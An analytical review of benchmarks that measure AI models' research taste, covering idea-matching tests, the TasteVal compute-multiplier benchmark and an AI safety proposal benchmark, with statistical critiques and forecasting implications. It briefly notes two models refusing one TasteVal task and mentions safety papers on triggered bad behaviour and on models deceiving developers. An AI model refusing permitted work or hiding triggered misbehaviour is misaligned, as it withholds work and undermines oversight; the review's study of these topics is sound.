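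The other advantages are harder to remove, and *IdeaTaste* treats the human level as a reference line rather than a result achieved under the same conditions. The 18% shows that the models' proposals differ a lot from what the field did, but not how well researchers would have scored if they had stopped reading at the end of 2025 and written 300 proposals.

Contamination doesn't seem to have helped the models. The two whose training ended before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four released in 2026, which may have been trained on some of the papers, reached 14%.

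### Where the proposals went elsewhere

The team concludes that models identify a field's directions fairly well but seldom propose the approaches its researchers take. In automated research, for example, once one model had assigned topics and could see earlier proposals, its batches covered most of the researchers' tasks and most of their methods, but only about half of their combinations of task and method.

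An AI proposal can address the same problem as a paper without matching its approach. One 2026 paper concerns models built from many "experts", too many to keep in fast memory at once. The researchers retrained the component that picks experts so that it would reuse those already loaded. An AI proposal on the same problem left the model unchanged and added software to predict which experts it would need and load them early. Both approaches sound sensible, but the AI's gets no credit because it differs from the researchers'.

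If the team is right, the models' main weakness is tactical. The evidence is mixed because it depends on how broadly one defines a direction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered many of the field's broad tasks, but its batches matched at most 3.4% of the automated research papers on their specific problem, compared with 19.1% when the human papers were matched against each other. It did even worse on research plans. Llama 4 Scout, the other model in this analysis, reached roughly a third of the human level on every part, so its approaches weren't especially weak compared with the other parts.

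Models also differ from researchers in mostly proposing new methods. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in at least 99% of its proposals in every setting. Researchers more often measured how existing systems behave or built datasets and tools. Strategic judgment includes knowing when a field needs a measurement more than another method.

### Overlooked ideas or weak ones

A proposal that matches nothing might be a good idea that the field missed. To check, the *IdeaTaste* team asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were proposals and half were 2026 papers. Within each half, 48 had a match on the other side and 48 didn't. Every document got two reviews. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

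| | Matched: papers / proposals | Unmatched: papers / proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50.0 / 39.2 | 49.0 / 37.9 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 / 66.2 | 76.3 / 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 / 54.2 | 72.4 / 46.6 |

The gap in expected success was 15 points for matched documents and 26 for unmatched ones. The team takes the larger gap as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

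The papers are a poor baseline for the proposals. Reviewers read each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, which raises its expected success score however promising the idea was beforehand. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Comparing the two groups of proposals with each other is fairer. The unmatched proposals scored 8 points lower than the matched ones on expected success, 5 lower on feasibility and only 1 lower overall. If individual scores typically vary by 30 points around their average, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so it could be partly due to chance.

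A bigger problem is that reviewers may not be able to tell which proposals are good. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ratings of AI research ideas before execution had almost no correlation with ratings afterwards. An average would also hide a few excellent ideas among many poor ones. If one unmatched proposal in a hundred were outstanding, a sample of 48 would contain none of them 62% of the time. The review is decent evidence that the typical unmatched proposal wasn't an overlooked excellent idea, but funders would care most about the exceptions.

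### What counts as a match

Across the six models, those that matched more human ideas did not tend to get higher ratings from reviewers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and had the highest, 46.9. *IdeaTaste* describes matching as a measure of whether models anticipate a community's choices, good or bad, and doesn't claim that a high match means high quality.

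Vague proposals may be part of the explanation, because a broad idea is easier to match. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, found signs of this in a test with a looser scoring rule. A model reads a topic's recent literature and proposes five ideas, and it scores a hit if at least one resembles a paper from roughly the next four months. A topic had 313 such papers on average. Given a short summary of the literature, GPT-4.1 scored a hit in 76% of the rounds and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 95%. An assessment that ignored whether the forecasts matched later papers rated Qwen2.5's as broader. Qwen2.5 kept its lead under stricter matching in several settings, so Li and colleagues don't attribute all of it to breadth.

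A hit rate of 95% and an idea score of 18% of the human level can therefore both be fair, because the hit rate measures whether any of five ideas resembles anything in a large set of papers, while the idea score measures how much of that set a batch of ideas covers, with most of the credit given for details.

Giving more credit for matching influential papers relaxes the assumption that every published path was good. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas, half with access to literature from before June 2023 and half without, and compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea that matched nothing scored zero. Otherwise it got the score of its best match, calculated as 0.6 times the paper's citation count (scaled to run from 0 to 1), plus 0.4 if the paper had appeared at a leading conference. Ideas written with the literature averaged 0.297,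 and the others 0.119. A model judge rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

The scores depend less on influence than the formula suggests. The median idea written with the literature scored 0.403, with 0.4 coming from the conference and almost nothing from citations. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from how often their ideas matched anything, 81% of the time with the literature and 42% without. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have seen some of the "future" papers. Jiang describes the six months from June to December as a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before June to leave a margin. Having seen those papers can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since the same model wrote both.

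Among the ideas written with the literature, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the measure would also give lower scores to ideas that really are novel, because an idea far from anything in the literature is less likely to resemble a published paper, even one from the next 30 months. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a drawback of using real publications.

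### The next step in a single project

Trehan and Chopra have models choose between a next step that a project's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper, which avoids having to search for a match. They collected 80 such pairs from 19 machine learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026.

As in Tong and colleagues' tests, a model counted as agreeing with the authors only if it picked their option in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Eight models agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs and preferred the alternative in both orders on 15.0% to 36.2%.

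In a pilot, ten people chose the authors' option 61.1% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%. The models saw each pair in both orders, but their results can be put on roughly the same scale. When a model's answer changes with the order, it has picked the authors' option exactly once, so half of these inconsistent pairs should count. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors on 67.5% of the pairs and was inconsistent on 17.5%, so it would score about 76%. The lowest-scoring model would score between 54% and 59%.

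The pilot is too limited to show that Gemini 3 Pro predicts researchers' preferences better than people do. It used only 23 of the 80 pairs and produced 95 choices, and participants could decline to answer. One group may have had harder questions than the other.

A program can also match the authors' choices without any judgment. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' option was closer in wording or meaning to the project description than the alternative, so a program that always picked the more similar option would have beaten all eight models.

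Trehan and Chopra don't treat the researchers' choice as the correct answer, and one example shows why. A project had built a team of AI agents to assist scientists, and its system sent each task to the right agent 90% of the time. The researchers wanted to give the system richer control over workflows and closer links to scientific computing facilities. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to make the agents more reliable on long tasks, arguing that at 90% per step, a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time. This argument is reasonable, and nothing in the researchers' list of future work refutes it.

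The models often shared these disagreements, with at least four consistently preferring the alternative on 24 of the 80 pairs. But most of the disagreements don't look informed. When Trehan and Chopra reran these cases and asked the models to predict what the authors would choose, the models still picked the alternative most of the time. A model that understood the authors' preference and disagreed with it should have switched to the authors' choice.

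The authors' option has another weakness as a criterion. It is work they said should come next, and researchers may list work they never intend to do. Experiments that appear in a finished paper are better evidence of what the researchers thought worth running. A test published in August 2026 used such experiments from four AI safety papers. Seven models were shown each paper's main finding but not its follow-up experiments, and could propose up to 64 experiments of their own. A strict model judge then counted how many of the hidden experiments they had recovered.

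The results varied more between papers than between models. For one paper, the models together recovered all eight hidden results, and for another only two of seven. The five they missed all involved one training technique that the main finding gave little reason to think of. Some of the models' own proposals for that paper seemed just as useful, such as testing whether an outsider could discover what triggered the bad behaviour. On each of the four papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered more experiments on average than the newer and stronger Claude Fable 5, but with four runs per paper these gaps were within the noise.

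The test treats each paper's experiments as a good plan, though other plans might be equally good. If so, a low score reflects how predictable the paper was more than it reflects the model's judgment. Telling a bad proposal from a good one that the researchers didn't think of would require running it or asking experts.

### Learning one researcher's preferences

Researchers in the same field often disagree about what to do next, so some tests use one person's choices as the standard instead of the path the field took. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-written ideas that answered 400 real research requests. For each researcher, the team trained one model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as the reward for training a small idea generator.

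On requests held out from this training, the two rating models matched their researchers' ordering of pairs of ideas 77% and 80% of the time. Most of what they learned was common to both researchers, since the model trained on one researcher's ratings also predicted the other's about 75% of the time. Models trained on ratings from three language models predicted the two researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time, so the researchers' tastes were much closer to each other than to the language models'.

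The trained generators did worse than the rating models. The researchers preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons, or 36 of 60 in total. Random choices would favor their own generator at least that often about 8% of the time.

This approach assumes that the individual researcher chose well, rather than the field. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for ideas that suit a particular researcher. Such a tool could save the researcher time, but it would also repeat the researcher's blind spots, and the ratings could not reveal them. Pooling many people's preferences, as Baig and colleagues did for AI safety proposals, helps only with blind spots that those people don't share.

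### Moments when the researcher went wrong

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a study of its researchers' sessions with a coding agent between January and March. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when a researcher's choice of direction was known to be poor, because it had sent the session on a detour before the work got back on track.

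Claude models saw only the work from before the detour and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

These figures can't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher each choose a good next step 80% of the time, independently. If we keep only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will have chosen well in 80% of them and will look far better. Keeping only the model's mistakes would make the researcher look better by the same amount.

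Anthropic says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It reports that on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate applied to Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers on average only if more than two-thirds of all such decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for professional researchers.

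The selection distorts comparisons between models much less, because all of them were tested on the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore decent evidence of progress, although each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The judge could also have favoured the style of newer Claude models. Having a panel of researchers judge some of the same suggestions would have helped to rule that out.

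With hindsight, the judge didn't have to assume that the researcher chose well, because it had evidence of what the choice led to. It had no such evidence for the models' suggestions, because nobody carried them out. The judge therefore compared a step known to have gone badly with an untested one that might also have failed.

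## Measuring experiment choice by compute saved

A fairer way to compare a model with a researcher is to let each run the experiments they choose on the same problem, and record the resources each uses to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn did this in *TasteVal*, released in October 2026. They measure computing time, so by their definition a researcher who needs less of it has better taste.

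### The Researcher and the Coder

A good idea can fail because the code for it is bad. In Si and colleagues' automated experiments, the share of ideas that ran depended heavily on which model coded them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divide the work between two roles. The Researcher, either a model or a human expert, reads the task, inspects the data, searches the web and describes each experiment in words. The Coder writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description.

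Two monitoring models keep the roles apart. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and the other rejects reports that contain advice or interpretation.

Each run gets 40 hours of use on one H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU), and has to finish within 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time, and time spent thinking counts only towards the 120-hour limit. After each experiment that produces a candidate solution, the Researcher sees that solution's score on a validation set. The final score comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

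The eight tasks are secret, so outsiders can't judge how good they are. They include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for one task they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million on which to train a small language model. Every language counts equally towards the score, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would repeat the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to decide how much repetition is worthwhile, how strictly to filter out spam, and which question to use GPU time on first. In a sample exchange, the first experiment is an equal split with no filtering, as a baseline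 for later experiments.

The human baseline comes from 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

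That standard is demanding because it compares each model's average over six runs per task with the best expert's result. With three experts per task on average, the best would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert if their results follow a bell curve.

### Compute saved and final scores

The *compute multiplier* compares how long two runs took to reach the final score of the weaker one. The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget, and the stronger run counts only the hours it took to first reach that score. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model is the weaker one, finishing after 40 hours with a score the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another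 average to 1.

This rule can give odd results when someone stops improving early. Suppose an expert reaches their final score after 10 hours, while a model takes 20 hours to reach the same score and then does slightly better. The model's multiplier is still 2, although the expert was faster. This doesn't seem to have distorted the main result much. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if the runs had ended earlier, the best model's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cut-off from 10 hours onwards.

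The *performance multiplier* is based only on final scores, not compute. It sets a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the expert baseline at 1, so a model scores 1.5 if it improves on the weak solution by 1.5 times as much as the expert baseline does.

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
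|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Human experts | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

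Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because multipliers vary enormously between tasks, and there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which refused to do one). The intervals also omit uncertainty from the choice of experts, because the calculation treats the experts' results as fixed. A different three experts on each task might have done better or worse.

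The figure of 2.30 is also indirect. Once a model passes the experts' best score, comparing it with them measures only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, then convert the result into expert units using models they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion factor varies up to ninefold between tasks.

Under the AI Futures Project's assumed distribution of taste, the best of three random researchers would be about 1.4 times as good as the median. That would put Opus 5.5 at about 3.3 times the median, a level about one researcher in 400 would reach. But the lower end of the interval would put it at only the 88th percentile, and the calculation treats the recruited experts as a random sample, which they weren't.

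### Why the two trends differ

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in pace.

This is probably because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. An expert passed early models' final scores within the first few hours, when a somewhat higher score took little extra time. Recent models finish close to the expert's final score, where a small improvement can take the expert many hours. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier roughly tripled and the compute multiplier rose about tenfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose by only 63%.

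This explanation fits another of Jaffe and Sherburn's results. With shorter budgets, when scores are probably still climbing steeply, the recent doubling time gets longer for the compute multiplier and shorter for the performance multiplier.

So part of the acceleration probably comes from the shape of the curve. The acceleration still matters to anyone who pays for compute, because research projects do progress slowly near the end. But the three-month figure is specific to these tasks and this budget, and a laboratory whose experiments follow a different curve would see a different rate.

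### What the savings cost

An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the GPU. An expert's run cost $9,123, mostly pay at $119 an hour. The cost gap is much larger than the compute gap because 40 hours on one GPU cost only about $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used. Cutting GPU time by a factor of 2.3 would save under $60. The same proportional saving becomes important when a single experiment uses thousands of GPUs.

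Models may also be able to save compute on experiments by thinking more. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 could not idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, and its total cost rose by 53%. The model searched the literature more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed conditions under which it would stop an experiment.

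### Taste or tuning

These measurements might capture only skill at raising a score, which is just part of what researchers mean by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition counts anything that saves compute, so a Researcher who has memorised every published recipe and tries them in a sensible order could get a high multiplier without having any original ideas.

To see how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

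- **Tuned:** an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published components, each used essentially as published.
- **Modified:** a change to the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs, including failed ones. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that models have improved on these tasks mainly through what they call shallow and moderate optimisation, and that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

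But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With only 24 submissions, a group that invents something one time in 20 would still have a 29% chance of inventing nothing. The labels are therefore good evidence that doing well on *TasteVal* doesn't require a new idea, but they don't show whether models or experts would come up with one when a problem required it.

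Whether the objection matters depends on how the number is used. A forecaster predicting how fast AI companies will use up their experimental compute doesn't need to know whether the savings come from insight or from diligence. The difference does matter to someone deciding whether to let a model set its own research agenda, because a recipe for raising a score doesn't help the model decide which score to raise.

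### Noise and missing scores

Some differences between models and experts don't show up in the multiplier. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed and seldom abandoned an idea midway. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts typically changed one thing at a time. This helps explain why the experts proposed about twice as many experiments.

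Ignoring noise is a serious weakness in a researcher. If ten variants are equally good, the one that scores best will beat the average by about 1.5 times the standard deviation between identical runs, and a researcher who ignores noise will adopt it and build on it. Ignoring noise may have done the models little harm here because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with low-noise scoring. In a field with noisier results, the experts' habit of accounting for noise would help more.

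Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without the validation set and the scoring program, telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both are large.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Designing a good measure is a form of research judgment, and only this part of *TasteVal* requires models to do it.

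The experts never attempted the tasks without a visible score, so nobody knows how much efficiency they would have lost. If they had also lost half, Opus 5.0 would still be roughly level with them. The drop shows that a visible score helps models a lot, but not whether it helps them more than it helps people.

### Predicting the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting, using 1,173 experiments from 120 of the runs. For each experiment, they gave models the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores, and asked them to predict the new validation score. Error is measured relative to the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, so an error of 0.5 means the prediction was off by half the typical change.

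Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster could get the average error below about 0.211, because training the same model again gives a slightly different score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine more times each. The newest models have closed half the gap between 0.608 and the limit, which puts their error at about 0.41 and means they have closed a little over 40% of the gap between 0.561 and the limit.

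The error in forecasting scores has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier doubles every three months, so better forecasts probably explain little of the multiplier's recent rise. The models may also have become better at thinking of experiments worth running, which this test doesn't measure because it gives them the experiment.

### What the figures would do to forecasts

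Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, which ties taste to general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the model imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on that index. On *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. Making the substitution changes the model's output as follows:

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With the *TasteVal* rate |
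|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "taste-only singularity" | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the one before. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They also tried the *TasteVal* rate in an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, the rate would make AI progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions if AI ran the whole laboratory, but only under the more favourable half if people still received a third of research spending.

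The substitution assumes that the recent trend continues. If it continued for a year, a model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts would have a successor about 37 times as efficient as them, which would match their 40-hour result in about 65 minutes of GPU time. Opus 5.5's experiments average about 100 minutes each, so its successor would have to match the experts before finishing its first experiment. New reference models could extend the scale beyond that point, but each would make its link to human performance less direct.

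It also assumes that strategic judgment, which *TasteVal* doesn't test, improves just as quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their results would be an upper bound if strategic judgment improves more slowly. They add that the tasks may make the models look better than they are, because scoring typically takes under ten minutes, everything runs on one GPU, and no task requires coordination with other people or agents.

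Other biases could make the figures too low. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve each model's performance, and AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments. A benchmark on one GPU also doesn't measure how well a model plans many experiments in parallel, a skill that may be improving faster. These biases could be as large as the ones that make the figures too high, but correcting for them wouldn't supply the missing evidence about problem choice.

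### Tests that mix judgment with execution

Most tests of AI research ability don't separate choosing experiments from running them. Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much the separation matters by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 with a separate Coder, a difference well within the noise. The single agent completed about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. For this model, at least, splitting the roles doesn't seem to have led the test to understate its ability.

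*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The paper's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That pace is close to *TasteVal*'s, but the two measures needn't reflect the same skill. A model can finish a long task by coding quickly and trying many poor ideas, or fail one because it chose a good idea but coded it badly.

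In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours making a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is calculated like the compute multiplier, with human hours in place of GPU hours. But it combines the person's judgment with the model's judgment and coding, so we can't tell which of these improved.

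Company records have the same problem, although they cover real work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported on research tasks that its staff had delegated to AI agents. The agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights that the success rate depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but about 25% for complex code that serves models to users. The low figure may reflect difficult programming more than poor judgment.

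The overall success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the rate will understate the improvement. A person has also already decided that each task is worth doing. In September 2026, OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* explained that people still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

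Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in such settings. Naam calculates that agents can complete tasks with 80% success at lengths 33 times longer in estimates based on METR's benchmark than in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than in Google's. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores, and tasks inside a company may depend on background knowledge that an agent lacks. Even so, we would expect a large gap if models are much less efficient when they have no clear score to work toward.

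METR has begun to test judgment more directly. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on tasks that included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November report included tasks in which models scored philosophical arguments and designed new evaluations of AI. The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, which is much closer to choosing a problem than anything in *TasteVal*. But the standard is again expert opinion, and a low rating means little until someone has checked how much the experts agree.

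## Expert agreement on AI safety proposals

Much AI safety research produces nothing that a program can score. For example, no experiment run today can confirm that a project has correctly anticipated how future models could deceive their developers. Often the only available measure is the opinion of experienced researchers, which is a poor measure if they disagree. Baig and colleagues released *TASTE* in August 2026 to test whether models can predict which safety proposals such researchers prefer. The team spent much of its effort finding preferences that other researchers shared.

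### How the proposals were made and scored

A model wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues began with 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pitch and wrote questions that might have motivated it, and the team added some of their own. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each of the final 45 questions. A model grader kept the best of every four, and these were rated by how closely they resembled the human pitches. A Claude agent, with some human feedback, then chose three varied proposals for each question, and Claude polished each to 200 to 250 words. This gave 135 proposals.

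This process may have made the test harder for models than for people. Claude had already discarded most of the proposals it could recognise as weak, so the remaining 135 probably differ mainly in ways it misses. A model could be good at sorting the original 3,600 proposals and still do no better than guessing on these 135, which is another case of range restriction.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant typical output from a language model, a 3 meant something a research trainee might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. About half of the scores were 1 or 2, and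 fewer than 2% were 5.

### How far the researchers agreed

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Nobody could raise this figure just by persuading their partner. The table shows how often the preferences matched, for proposals that answered the same question:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
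|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.1 for a single researcher, compared with an average of 0.34 for journal reviewers. After discussion, agreement reached 68% only among preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence.

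Baig and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement from 53% to 68% to discussion and the confidence filter together, but the evidence that discussion helps is weak. Across all confidence levels, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Among strongly confident researchers it rose by nine points, but that is about one standard error, with only about 60 to 75 comparisons at each stage. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. Baig and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion adds something averaging doesn't, but that comparison uses a similarly small sample. They also found much lower agreement on 24 further questions, where the proposals came from a different process and only four of the researchers took part.

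The recorded discussions show why people disagreed. A Claude model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- **Different expectations about facts**, such as how well a technique will generalise: 23%
- **Different weights** on importance, tractability and novelty: 21%
- **One researcher misread the proposal:** 17%
- **One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work:** 9%
- **Confusing text:** 6%
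- **Uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question:** 5%
- **Other causes:** 19%

More time and clearer writing could remove the misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which together make up about a third of the total. Experiments could in principle settle the disputes about facts. But if one researcher cares more about novelty and another about whether the project can be finished, further evidence may never lead them to agree, and a benchmark has to score one of them as correct.

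### What the filters did to the score

For each pair of proposals in the benchmark, one researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They allowed pairs of proposals that answered different questions, because there are far more of them. These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of those pairs, the two proposals answer different questions.

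Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the one who set the answer. The proposal with the higher score matched the answer 77% of the time. Choosing at random which pairs to drop to enforce the limit gave figures from 70% to 82%. In their summary, Baig and colleagues report 83%, which counts only the 50 of 92 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

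On this evidence, safety researchers agree about proposals in general not much more than half the time. Neither figure measures that general rate. The 77% is how often they agree with a confident colleague who saw a wide gap between two proposals. The benchmark contains only 18 such pairs, although four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions make 540 comparisons.

The benchmark therefore tests differences that at least one expert found obvious. A low score would be a bad sign, because a model that fails to detect large differences is unlikely to detect small ones. A high score would be less informative, because funders mostly need help choosing among proposals that all look good.

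The filters also left a benchmark that mostly reflects a few people's taste. Six of the ten researchers supplied its 92 answers, but three of them supplied 79, including 38 from one person. A model could match these three closely and still disagree with most of the field.

Baig and colleagues call 77% expert human performance, but a model that scored higher wouldn't have shown better judgment, as with models that imitate conference reviewers. If each researcher departs from the group's shared opinion equally often and independently of the others, a model that had learned only that opinion would score about 87%.

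### Nineteen models and nineteen coins

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest available reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

If a judge guesses on 92 independent pairs, the score has a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. The best of 19 guessers would on average score about 60%, the same as Fable 5. The 19 scores as a group also look like guessing, because their average of 52% and standard deviation of 5.1 points are very close to the 50% and 5.2 points expected from guessers.

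The true margin is even wider, because the pairs aren't independent. When the two scores must differ by at least two points, a proposal that scored 4 is always the better one in its pairs, and a proposal that scored 2 is always the worse one. A model that underrates a good proposal will therefore tend to get all of that proposal's pairs wrong. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92 pairs. If a model got each of these four proposals' pairs either all right or all wrong, the standard error would be almost 12 points. If its answers about the same proposal correlated at only 0.3, the standard error would be about 8 points.

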